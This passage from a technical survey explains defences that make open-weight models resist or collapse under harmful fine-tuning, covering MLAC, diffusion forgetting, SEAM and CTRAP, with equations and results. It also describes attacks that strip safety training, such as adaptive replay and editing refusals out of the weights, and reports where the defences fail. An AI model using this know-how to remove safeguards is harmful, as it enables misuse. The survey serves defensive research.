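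*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues) sorts fifteen defences by which part of the attacker's goal they try to block. Twelve use anchoring, which aims to keep the loss on harmful answers high. Among these, Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal activations, RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the harmful loss fall but aims to make the loss on general tasks rise. CTRAP trains the model to collapse after a simulated attack, SEAM makes harmful and harmless gradients oppose each other, and *SDD* (2025) trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts.

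This classification groups methods by their intended effect, and some fit more than one category. Yi and colleagues tested RepNoise as one of two unlearning methods, while Zloczower and colleagues count it as anchoring. SEAM combines self-destruction with anchoring because it also trains refusals.

The two strategies can even share a training objective. Several of the fifteen methods simulate an attack during training and then evaluate the attacked model:

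$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{the weights after a simulated attack on } \theta$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the defence. Training produces an anchoring defence if the penalty $R$ is large when the attacked model complies with harmful requests, and a self-destruction defence if $R$ is large when the attacked model is still good at ordinary tasks.

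Anchoring is still the more common approach. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, add a layer to the model that stops harmful examples from changing the layers before it. Every term in the gradient through this layer contains the product of the activations $h$ and a fixed matrix $W$. They choose $W$ so that this product is close to zero for harmful text, and add a second module to restore the model's normal output. When an attack fails this way, the model doesn't lose any general skills. The method assumes that the attacker can't remove or bypass the added layer, but someone with full control of the weights could. The curvature-based method of Nguyen and colleagues is an example of weak resistance. They describe it as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and found that stronger resistance reduced overall performance.

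A self-destruction defence has to leave the model's skills intact until someone starts harmful training. Damaging them before release would also frustrate attackers, but the developer would have to release a bad model. Once harmful training has made the skills collapse, the damage should be permanent, because otherwise the attacker can repair the model and carry on.

### Task blocking and the first "self-destructing models"

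*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name, but its method does not fit the definition above. The goal, called task blocking, is to make a harmful task so hard to learn that an attacker would do as well starting from an untrained network, while keeping the model useful for its intended task.

They measure how much pretraining helps the attacker. Let $M(f(\theta, D_n))$ be the performance on the harmful task after someone fine-tunes the weights $\theta$ on $n$ examples using procedure $f$, and let $\theta_r$ be random starting weights. The benefit of pretraining is

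$$E^n_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_f M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_f M(f(\theta_r, D_n))$$

where the attacker's budget limits how many procedures they can try. If a pretrained model reaches 85% accuracy with 50 examples and an untrained one reaches 65%, pretraining is worth 20 points to the attacker. Task blocking should reduce this to zero or less. Henderson and colleagues define a similar measure for computing power but tested only the one for data.

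Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), trains the model against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker takes a copy of the current model, adds an output layer for the harmful task and fine-tunes the copy for $K$ steps. The program records the copy's loss on the harmful task after each step. It also records the loss of the original, unattacked weights on the task that the developer wants to keep. Then it updates those weights:

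$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \left( L_{\text{wanted}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k) \right)$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the copy's weights after $k$ steps of the simulated attack. The update improves the wanted skill and makes the harmful task harder to learn. The simulated attacker also adjusts its output layer and learning rate to lower the harmful loss.

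When a harmful task has two possible answers, a model can raise its loss on that task by always choosing the wrong one. An attacker could then get every answer right by reversing the model's outputs. MLAC therefore fits the best linear correction to the attacker's outputs before measuring the loss, so that swapping the labels doesn't raise it.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The desired task was to identify each person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender. They replaced pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even an untrained network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 training steps, they gave a test attacker 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings and let it tune them on the evaluation data, which made the test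 harder for the defence. They repeated this search six times.

The blocked model was almost no better than an untrained network at learning to identify gender, at every amount of data tested. An older method that removes information about gender without simulating fine-tuning had no visible effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to produce near-random performance, even though the test attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model also learned to identify professions from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had already trained it on that task. Henderson and colleagues left tests of other harmless tasks, larger models and adapter-based attacks to future work.

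MLAC does not couple the harmful task to the wanted one. Its objective includes the wanted skill only at $\theta$, before the attack, and not at $\theta_k$. The profession tests also fine-tuned the model on professions, so they don't measure how well it classifies professions after fine-tuning on gender. An attacker who fails to train the model to identify gender may still have an excellent profession classifier. Zloczower and colleagues therefore class MLAC as anchoring. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), who developed SEAM in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, likewise argue that such models are vulnerable to high learning rates and large amounts of harmful data because the two objectives are not linked.

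Replacing $L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k)$ with $L_{\text{wanted}}(\theta_k)$ in the update would turn MLAC into a self-destruction method, because training would then make the wanted skill fail after a simulated attack. MLAC and self-destruction methods may differ less for chatbots than for classifiers. An untrained language model can't write a sentence, so for a chatbot to be no better than an untrained model at learning to answer harmful questions, it would have to lose its ability to write during the attack, at least in response to those questions.

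### Separating harmful images from clean ones

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024) explicitly set out to use forgetting as a defence in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*. They worked with Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that generate images from text. In training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise bit by bit. Stable Diffusion does both with latents, which are compressed representations of images.

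One defence for image models uses forgetting in two ways. Before release, the defender trains the model on clean images while moving its representation of harmful images away from real ones, so that it forgets how to make them. After release, the defender expects real harmful images to be so far from what the model has learned that an attacker would have to teach it a difficult new task. For both purposes, the defender tries to increase the distance between clean and harmful images.

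Part of the training objective is a contrastive loss, which pulls similar items together and pushes different ones apart. Let $z_i$ be the latent that the model predicts for harmful prompt $i$, and let $\bar z_{\text{harm}}$ and $\bar z_{\text{clean}}$ be the average latents for harmful and clean images. The loss is

$$L_c = \sum_i \left( \lVert z_i - \bar z_{\text{harm}}\rVert^2 - \lambda_c \max\!\left(0,\; \lVert z_i - \bar z_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2 - l\right) \right)$$

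They set $\lambda_c = 1$ and $l = 0$. If $\bar z_{\text{harm}}$ is the average of the same $n$ harmful latents, the loss then simplifies to

$$L_c = -\,n\,\lVert \bar z_{\text{harm}} - \bar z_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2$$

For example, if two harmful latents are at 4 and 6 on a line and the clean average is at 0, the loss is $(1 - 16) + (1 - 36) = -50$. This is minus twice the squared distance between the harmful average, 5, and the clean average, so lowering the loss moves the two averages apart. The formula does not include what would happen to clean images if someone later trained the model on harmful ones.

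The model also needs a wrong target for harmful prompts, and Pan and colleagues tried two ways of providing one. Latent transformation replaces the estimated latent $\hat z$ of a harmful image with $R\hat z + b$, which moves it elsewhere in the latent space. Noise guidance shifts the average of the training noise for harmful images from the usual 0 to, for instance, −1, so that the model learns to remove the wrong noise when it gets a harmful prompt. Both methods mix in normal training on clean images, which is a form of replay.

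They applied each method for 200 training steps and then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on harmful images for only 20 steps. The table gives the results for sexual images. The flagged rate is the share of images that at least one of two automatic detectors classified as inappropriate, and the NSFW score comes from a separate detector. ESD-Nudity is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which other researchers had already removed nudity.

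| Model | Flagged before attack | Flagged after | NSFW score before | NSFW score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, undefended | 36% | 42% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| With latent transformation | 24% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| With noise guidance | 23% | 24% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| ESD-Nudity, no added defence | 25% | 34% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| With latent transformation | 26% | 19% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
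| With noise guidance | 22% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The ESD-Nudity comparison is more informative because ordinary Stable Diffusion already produces such images, so the attack can increase them only a little. The attack raised ESD-Nudity's flagged rate by nine percentage points without further defence, while the rate fell slightly in the defended versions. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

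To see whether the attack also damaged clean images, Pan and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real photographs and is lower for better images. These figures are for noise guidance:

| Model | FID before attack | FID after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, undefended | 14.44 | 15.21 | +0.77 |
| ESD-Nudity, no added defence | 17.65 | 18.32 | +0.67 |
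| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with noise guidance | 19.27 | 21.98 | +2.71 |
| ESD-Nudity with noise guidance | 19.39 | 23.09 | +3.70 |

The undefended rows show how much image quality the attack removes without the defence. The defended models lost about three to six times as much, so the method did add some forgetting of clean skills, but only a little. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding the defence worsened the FID by 4.83, more than the attack did afterwards, and that loss would affect every user. Pan and colleagues describe the clean images after an attack as slightly worse in colour and texture. In another test, harmful fine-tuning lowered an automatic rating of the images' visual appeal by 1% to 2%, a loss an attacker would hardly notice, while fine-tuning on clean images raised it a little.

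A longer attack gave a stronger hint of collapse. When Pan and colleagues increased the attack from 1 to 100 steps, the NSFW score stayed around 0.5 until about step 80 and then dropped suddenly to about 0.4, while image quality declined. They take this as possible evidence of catastrophic forgetting but call it counterintuitive and don't explain it. They also trained a stronger version for 2,000 steps on more data. After 200 steps of attack, only 3.5% of its images were flagged. But its FID was already 30.15 before the attack, about twice that of the original model, so much of this protection may come from permanent damage.

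Making harmful images a distant task is different from making harmful training destroy clean skills, and may even work against it. If the developer moves harmful and clean images apart inside the model, their activations should overlap less, so harmful training should do less damage to clean images. But the wrong targets also give the model larger errors on real harmful images, which produce larger updates. The FID results suggest that this second effect was slightly stronger here, but the training objective controls neither the direction of those updates nor how much damage they do. Pan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also undo the separation by first training the model to bring clean and harmful latents back together, then fine-tuning it as usual.

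### Damage to related skills

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, came closer to self-destruction. Two of them also worked on the paper by Pan and colleagues. They start with a model that has unlearned a concept such as nudity, simulate an attack that moves its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and minimise

$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L_{\text{harm}}(\theta') - \zeta\left[L_{\text{clean}}(\theta') - L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\right]$$

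where $\zeta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The $-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')$ term is an anchoring objective, since it keeps the harmful loss high after the attack. The term in brackets is the rise in the clean loss that the attack causes, and training makes it as large as possible. For a small attack step of size $\tau$, this second part is approximately

$$\tau\,\zeta\; g_{\text{harm}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

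so minimising it pushes the harmful and clean gradients into opposition. SEAM uses the same idea in language models.

Gao and colleagues applied this to six unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned each for 300 steps on images from a single harmful prompt. After this fine-tuning, 23% to 60% of the images from the ordinary unlearned models contained nudity, compared with 15% to 43% from the versions with the added objective. The defence reduced the harm in every case, but the attack still recovered much of the lost ability.

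One test for self-destruction was to prompt a defended model for pictures of a woman during the attack, because the model would need that skill to draw nudity. After a single step, the picture had no human features. By step 12, the model had become better at drawing women again, though the quality was still low. This meets part of the definition, since harmful training damaged a harmless skill. But that skill is closely related to the harmful one, and the model may still have been able to draw buildings or landscapes well. The attack also repaired some of the damage it had caused, without the attacker having to add clean images.

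## Making harmful and harmless gradients oppose each other

SEAM, short for self-destructive language model, is meant to ensure that harmful training damages all of a language model's abilities, not just closely related skills. Before release, Wang and colleagues train the model until the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposing directions. A training step that improves the model's answers to harmful requests should then make its other answers worse.

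### What one harmful training step does

Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss $L_h$ on harmful requests with compliant answers, and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss $L_b$ on harmless (benign) instructions. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$c = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposed. SEAM includes $c$ in the training loss, so training pushes it towards −1. If an attacker then takes one small step on harmful data at learning rate $\eta$, the two losses change by about

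$$\Delta L_h \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_h\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,c\,\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert$$

Suppose the harmful gradient has length 2, the benign gradient has length 0.5, the cosine between them is −0.8 and the learning rate is 0.01. A gradient step on harmful data lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 and raises the benign loss by 0.01 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.008. A step on benign data lowers the benign loss by 0.0025 and raises the harmful loss by 0.008, so a legitimate user's ordinary fine-tuning should make the model less likely to comply with harmful requests.

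The cosine depends on the angle between the gradients, not their lengths. If the benign gradient had length 0.05, the cosine could still be −0.8, but the benign loss would rise by only 0.0008. In a well-trained model, the gradient on general text is small, and the cosine term does not make it larger. The damage can still build up over many steps, because near a minimum the benign loss gets steeper as the weights move away from it.

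SEAM also sets the cosine only at and around the released weights. Both gradients change as the attacker trains, and the developer can't control the angle between them after release. *A Few Steps Further*, which calls this design a coupling trap, makes the same objection. Only experiments can show whether the opposition lasts long enough to ruin the model.

### The unlearning and refusal terms

In the example, the benign loss rises by 0.2 for each unit the attacker lowers the harmful loss. If that ratio held throughout, lowering the harmful loss by 1 would do little damage, but lowering it by 10 would raise the benign loss by 2, which cuts the probability of each correct token by a factor of about seven. The developer can therefore increase the damage by making the attack require a larger reduction in the harmful loss.

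This is the purpose of SEAM's unlearning term, which raises the harmful loss before release. The full objective is

$$L(\theta) = -\log L_h(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \beta\,c(\theta)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ by default. The logarithm stops the unlearning from running away. Its gradient is $-g_h / L_h$, so the push has half its full strength when the harmful loss is 2 and a tenth when it is 10. Wang and colleagues apply the unlearning layer by layer, a technique they took from RepNoise.

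$L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the ordinary training loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote in reply to the same harmful prompts. No term trains the model on benign answers to keep its general skills, so the benign data enter only through the cosine. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved general performance better than training on benign data. They suggest that training on refusals steadies the model's internal representations of harmful prompts while the unlearning term disturbs them. It also helps with models whose original safety training was incomplete.

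### Estimating the gradient without the Hessian

To minimise the cosine, the training program needs the cosine's own gradient. Since the cosine already contains gradients, this involves second derivatives:

$$\nabla c = \frac{H_h\,u_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{H_b\,u_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}, \qquad u_h = \hat g_b - c\,\hat g_h, \quad u_b = \hat g_h - c\,\hat g_b$$

Here $H_h$ and $H_b$ are the Hessians of the two losses, and $\hat g_h$ and $\hat g_b$ are the gradients scaled to length 1. The vector $u_h$ is the part of the benign direction perpendicular to the harmful one, and $u_b$ is the part of the harmful direction perpendicular to the benign one.

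A full Hessian is far too large to store, but the formula only needs the product of each Hessian with one vector. That product describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along the vector. The program can therefore move the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ and compare the gradients before and after:

$$H_h\,u_h \approx \frac{g_h(\theta + \epsilon\,u_h) - g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

For example, take a single weight $w$ with loss $w^3$. Its slope is $3w^2$ and its curvature is $6w$, which is 6 at $w = 1$. Increasing $w$ by $\epsilon = 0.001$ raises the slope from 3 to 3.006003, so the estimated curvature is $0.006003 / 0.001 = 6.003$.

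Wang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of $\nabla c$ is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{M_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{M_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}\right) + O(\epsilon^2)$$

where $M_h$ and $M_b$ limit how fast each Hessian can change near the current weights. In the example with one weight, the curvature changes at a rate of 6, and half of 0.001 times 6 is 0.003, which is the error found above.

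The proof extends the Taylor expansion of each gradient by one more term. This leftover term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} M \epsilon^2 \lVert u\rVert^2$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ and using $\lVert u\rVert^2 = 1 - c^2 \leq 1$ gives the bound. The estimate therefore improves as the gradients become opposed. At a cosine of −0.8, the main part of the bound shrinks to 36% of the stated value.

The bound gets weaker when a gradient is small. If the harmful gradient has length 2, the benign gradient has length 0.5, and $M$ is the same for both, the benign data contribute four times as much error as the harmful data. The bound also leaves out rounding error, which grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks because the program subtracts two nearly identical gradients. Wang and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ by experiment. They used $10^{-3}$ because values of $10^{-6}$, or of $10^{-2}$ and above, either harmed the model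 before any attack or weakened the later collapse. The theorem covers only the accuracy of the developer's training updates, so it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens when an attacker trains the model.

The cosine term requires extra gradients, which roughly triple SEAM's training time. SEAM takes slightly longer to train than TAR but less time than RepNoise. The developer only has to do this training once.

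### Attacks on the defended model

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat. Wang and colleagues trained the defence for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories, and 4,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then attacked the model with full fine-tuning on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates.

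The harmfulness score is the average score that a trained classifier gives the model's responses. Capability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, truthfulness and common sense, including MMLU, where guessing would get roughly 25%. The results after an attack are averages of 20 runs:

| Learning rate of the attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
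| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model became very harmful while losing at most two points of capability. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the defended model lost 25 points, so the defence caused nearly all of that damage. This is much stronger evidence of engineered forgetting than the small changes in image quality that Pan and colleagues measured.

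However, the defended model never complied with harmful requests at any of these learning rates. At the three lower rates it still refused, though it had lost between 3 and 12 points of capability. At the two higher rates it produced strings of common words such as "the" and "to". SEAM therefore mixes anchoring with self-destruction. When GPT-4o replaced the classifier as judge, it found at most 2% of the responses harmful. The comparison included six other defences, among them Vaccine, RepNoise and TAR. Models protected by most of these became much more harmful at rates of $8\times10^{-5}$ and above and lost little capability.

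Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its capability exceeds 30%. They attacked the Llama-2 version in eleven ways, varying the amount of data, the learning rate, the optimiser and the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA. None of the attacks compromised it by this definition.

They also tried much lower learning rates over many more steps. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps makes these runs comparable with the main ones. Because the attacks used a version of Adam, the product indicates how far a weight can move in a steady direction:

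| Learning rate × steps | Learning rate | Steps | Harmfulness | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0125 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 250 | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.0125 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 2,500 | 9.7% | 40.5% |
| 0.0125 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 12,500 | 9.9% | 39.2% |
| 0.02 | $8\times10^{-5}$ | 250 | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.025 | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 250 | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.05 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 250 | 0.0% | 26.6% |
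| 0.05 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 50,000 | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| 0.0625 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 12,500 | 0.0% | 25.7% |

Runs with the same product of learning rate and number of steps ended with similar capability, even when one took 200 times as many steps as another. The model collapsed when this product reached somewhere between 0.02 and 0.025. Lowering the learning rate and training for longer did not prevent the collapse, which seems to depend on how far the weights move. An attack that achieved compliance while moving the weights less might avoid it.

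Two of the slower runs also ended with harmfulness just below the 10% limit and capability around 40%. These scores come from the end of each run, so it is unclear how harmful the model became before it collapsed. An attacker could save a copy of the model at any point before the collapse.

### Which parts of the method matter

Wang and colleagues removed each term of the objective in turn. Without the refusal term, the model performed close to chance before any attack. Without the unlearning term, attacks did less damage to capability, which fits the idea that this term increases the amount of training an attack needs. Without the cosine term, attacks hardly changed capability, so this term makes the model self-destruct.

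Varying the weight $\beta$ of the cosine term led to the same conclusion. At $\beta = 0.0001$, an attack with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ raised harmfulness to 67.5% and left capability at 47.3%. At $\beta = 0.001$, the same attack reduced capability to 25.1% and harmfulness to zero. Raising $\beta$ to 1 lowered capability to 46.1% before the attack. Varying the weight of the refusal term between 0.01 and 5 made little difference.

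The choice of harmless data also made little difference. With 4,000 maths problems in place of Alpaca, the strongest attack still reduced capability to 25.4%. The four capability tests have little to do with maths problems, so opposing the gradient for one kind of harmless text seems to have opposed the gradients for others too.

They also plotted the gradients of several layers for harmful and benign batches. In these plots, the defended model's two groups were more than 90 degrees apart. However, the main plots leave out the direction in which the gradients vary most, so the full angle could be much smaller. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) point in opposite directions if one ignores the first coordinate, but the full angle between them is only about 37 degrees. The ablations are better evidence that the cosine term works.

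### Exceptions in the results

Some of the other experiments produced compromised models by the rule that Wang and colleagues set. In one, they trained the defence on seven of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with examples from the rest. The weakest attack produced 11.7% harmfulness and left capability at 49.7%. Two newer Llama models also crossed both limits:

| Defended model | Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness | Harmfulness without SEAM | Capability before | Capability after |
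| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, unseen categories | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 11.7% | 27.1% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 12.6% | 78.0% | 55.2% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 17.5% | 77.4% | 51.0% | 40.4% |

These breaches are narrow, and SEAM still prevented more than half of the harmfulness in all three cases. An attacker willing to lose only a tenth of the model's capability would also reject both newer models, which lost 36% and 21%. The result on unseen categories is more troubling, because that model lost only about 2%. Stronger attacks on the same model did cause the intended loss of capability, which fell to 26.6% at the highest learning rate.

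One attack left Qwen2.5-3B with a harmfulness score of 52.5% and a capability score of 25.7%. The classifier may have marked nonsense as harmful, since Wang and colleagues note that it tends to react to affirmative words such as "yes" and "sure". Either way, a model that scores no better than guessing would be of little use to an attacker.

The defence also lowered the newer models' performance more, even before any attack. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.5% to 55.2%, while Llama-2-7B lost less than one point. That loss would affect every user of the released model. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test very large ones because of the computation required.

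Other attacks failed without making the model self-destruct. In one experiment, the attacker mixed harmful examples into Alpaca data. When 20% of the data was harmful, the undefended model reached 76.6% harmfulness and the defended one 9.5%. The defended model's capability was 50.8%, compared with 51.5% after training on Alpaca alone. Wang and colleagues call this "graceful utility degradation", but a drop of 0.7 points is very small. The model resisted the attack and kept its skills, as a model with an anchoring defence would. They tested no share above 20%, so it is unclear whether a model trained on more harmful data would start complying with harmful requests before it collapsed.

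LoRA attacks with 10,000 harmful examples had a similar result, leaving harmfulness between 5.1% and 8.6% and capability between 43.6% and 48.6%. The damage was greater when LoRA changed more of the model's weight matrices. This suggests the collapse depends on an attack changing the model extensively, but many attackers would try LoRA first, which takes little compute.

An independent test was much less favourable. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 73.4% of the time with SEAM and 76.6% without it. They trained their own version of the defence, so differences in training may partly explain why their results were worse, but a developer would need the method to work despite such differences.

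### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows how SEAM works could try to keep the model's general skills intact during the attack. Wang and colleagues simulated this by adding the loss on Alpaca data to the attacker's objective, which is a form of replay. As they raised its weight from 0 to 0.2, harmfulness went from 3.1% to 9.4% and capability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Replay therefore gained the attacker a little on both measures without crossing the 10% limit, and they tested no higher weights. (At the four weights above zero, the harmfulness scores are almost identical to those from the mixed-data experiment: 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.4, compared with 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.5. This is odd for two different attacks and may be a reporting error.)

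In another test, the attacker tried to undo the trap by adding a loss term that rewards harmful and harmless gradients for pointing the same way. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ this backfired: capability was 35.5% instead of 42.7%, and harmfulness was only 8.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape is too irregular for the attacker to retrace the path of the defence training. However, they tried only one weight for the attacker's term, and it was as small as the weight in the defence.

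Freezing the model's middle layers reduced the damage at most learning rates, but harmfulness stayed below 7%. Adding random noise to the attacker's gradients changed little, and the paper concludes that the defence does not depend on the attacker following the harmful gradient exactly. But this is a fairly easy test, because random noise mostly cancels out over hundreds of steps and leaves the average direction unchanged.

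SEAM gave almost no protection against an attack that edits refusals out of the weights without any fine-tuning, because SEAM relies on opposing gradients and this attack does not follow a gradient. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on the defended Llama-2 model and 99% on the undefended one. Further training on 500 more varied refusals cut the attack's success rate to 36%.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could design a method to get around the trap, for instance by training for one harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities. Such an attacker would need the model to comply only with the categories of harmful request relevant to their crime, not all 14.

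### Fine-tuning for legitimate purposes

The defended model learned ordinary tasks about as well as the undefended one. The scores below are for each task after fine-tuning on it, or on related data:

| Task | Undefended | SEAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news stories | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |
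| MMLU questions on maths and logic | 44.7% | 43.3% |
| MMLU questions on medicine | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| MMLU questions on law and politics | 52.8% | 53.5% |

These scores cover only the skill the user was training. Wang and colleagues measured general capability after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and it rose from 50.9% to 51.5%. But Alpaca is the easiest case for the defence, because they had also used it to set the direction of the benign gradient.

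A harder case is data that resemble harmful requests but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The defended model might treat these as an attack and collapse. To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts with helpful answers. They then measured refusals on a separate set of safe and unsafe prompts:

| | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts | Capability |
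| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended, before fine-tuning | 24% | 100% | 51.6% |
| Undefended, after | 14% | 90% | 52.6% |
| SEAM, before fine-tuning | 16% | 100% | 50.8% |
| SEAM, after | 8% | 98% | 52.4% |

The defended model refused fewer safe prompts than the undefended one, both before and after fine-tuning, and it kept more of its refusals to unsafe prompts. But this test used LoRA, under which even openly harmful data did not make the model collapse. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether full fine-tuning on sensitive data, by a medical or security company for example, would trigger the collapse.

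### Trying to restore a destroyed model

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a Llama-2 model whose capability had fallen to 24.5% after an attack. They trained it on 10,000 examples for 50 rounds, using Alpaca data, harmful data or an equal mixture of the two. That is 500,000 examples counting repeats, compared with 1,000 in the original attack. Capability reached 25.5% with Alpaca data, 24.9% with harmful data and 25.8% with the mixture, far below the original model's 51.6%. Harmfulness stayed at 0.1% or less.

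This looks very different from the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found, where brief training restored nearly everything. The wording of prompts or a shift in the model's outputs could hardly explain a failure to recover after so much training. Still, the experiment covers only one destroyed model and one learning rate, and repeating 10,000 examples 50 times is a poor substitute for varied text. Wang and colleagues suggest that a full repair might take as much compute as training from scratch, but they did not measure this.

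An attacker with open weights would seldom need to repair a damaged model, because the original download still works. The damage therefore protects against this attacker only if it recurs in every fine-tuning run that would otherwise produce a harmful and capable model.

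## Training for collapse, and training on irrelevant answers

Wang and colleagues' objective for SEAM never evaluates the model after an attack. CTRAP (collapse trap) evaluates the model after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, and trains it to produce nonsense at that point. SDD (self-degraded defence) trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests, without simulating an attack. It relies on the theory that an attacker who trains away those answers will also ruin the model's ability to answer anything else well.

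### Rehearsing one harmful step

To train a model to collapse, a developer needs a loss that measures collapse. Yi and colleagues choose a fixed token $e$, the word "error", and define

$$L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(e \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from an ordinary conversation, $y$ is its normal answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. A model that gives "error" a probability of one in 100,000 at every position has a collapse loss of 11.5. A model that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01, and would write "error error error" in reply to almost anything.

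The full objective is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$$

with $\lambda = \alpha = 0.1$ by default. At each training step, the program first computes the gradient of the loss on harmful requests with compliant answers. It then works out where the weights would land if an attacker took one step of size $\alpha$ along that gradient. Finally it measures the collapse loss at those hypothetical weights, and adjusts the real weights to lower it.

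The alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the real model usable. Yi and colleagues compute it on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary helpful dialogue. They use the same UltraChat conversations for the collapse loss, so the model learns to give the proper answer at $\theta$ and to write "error" at $\theta'$, a short distance away.

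For a small simulated step,

$$L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) - \alpha\; g_{\text{harm}} \cdot g_{\text{collapse}}$$

where the two $g$ terms are the gradients of the harmful loss and the collapse loss. The alignment loss stops the first term from falling far, since a model that already writes "error" is useless. The remaining way to lower the total is to make the two gradients point in the same direction, so that learning to comply is also learning to collapse.

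The exact gradient of the trap term also contains the Hessian of the harmful loss, because changing $\theta$ changes the simulated step. Yi and colleagues count only three gradient evaluations per training step, one for each loss, so they probably leave the Hessian out. With this common shortcut, training mostly changes what the model would do after a step in the harmful gradient's existing direction, and does not directly adjust that direction.

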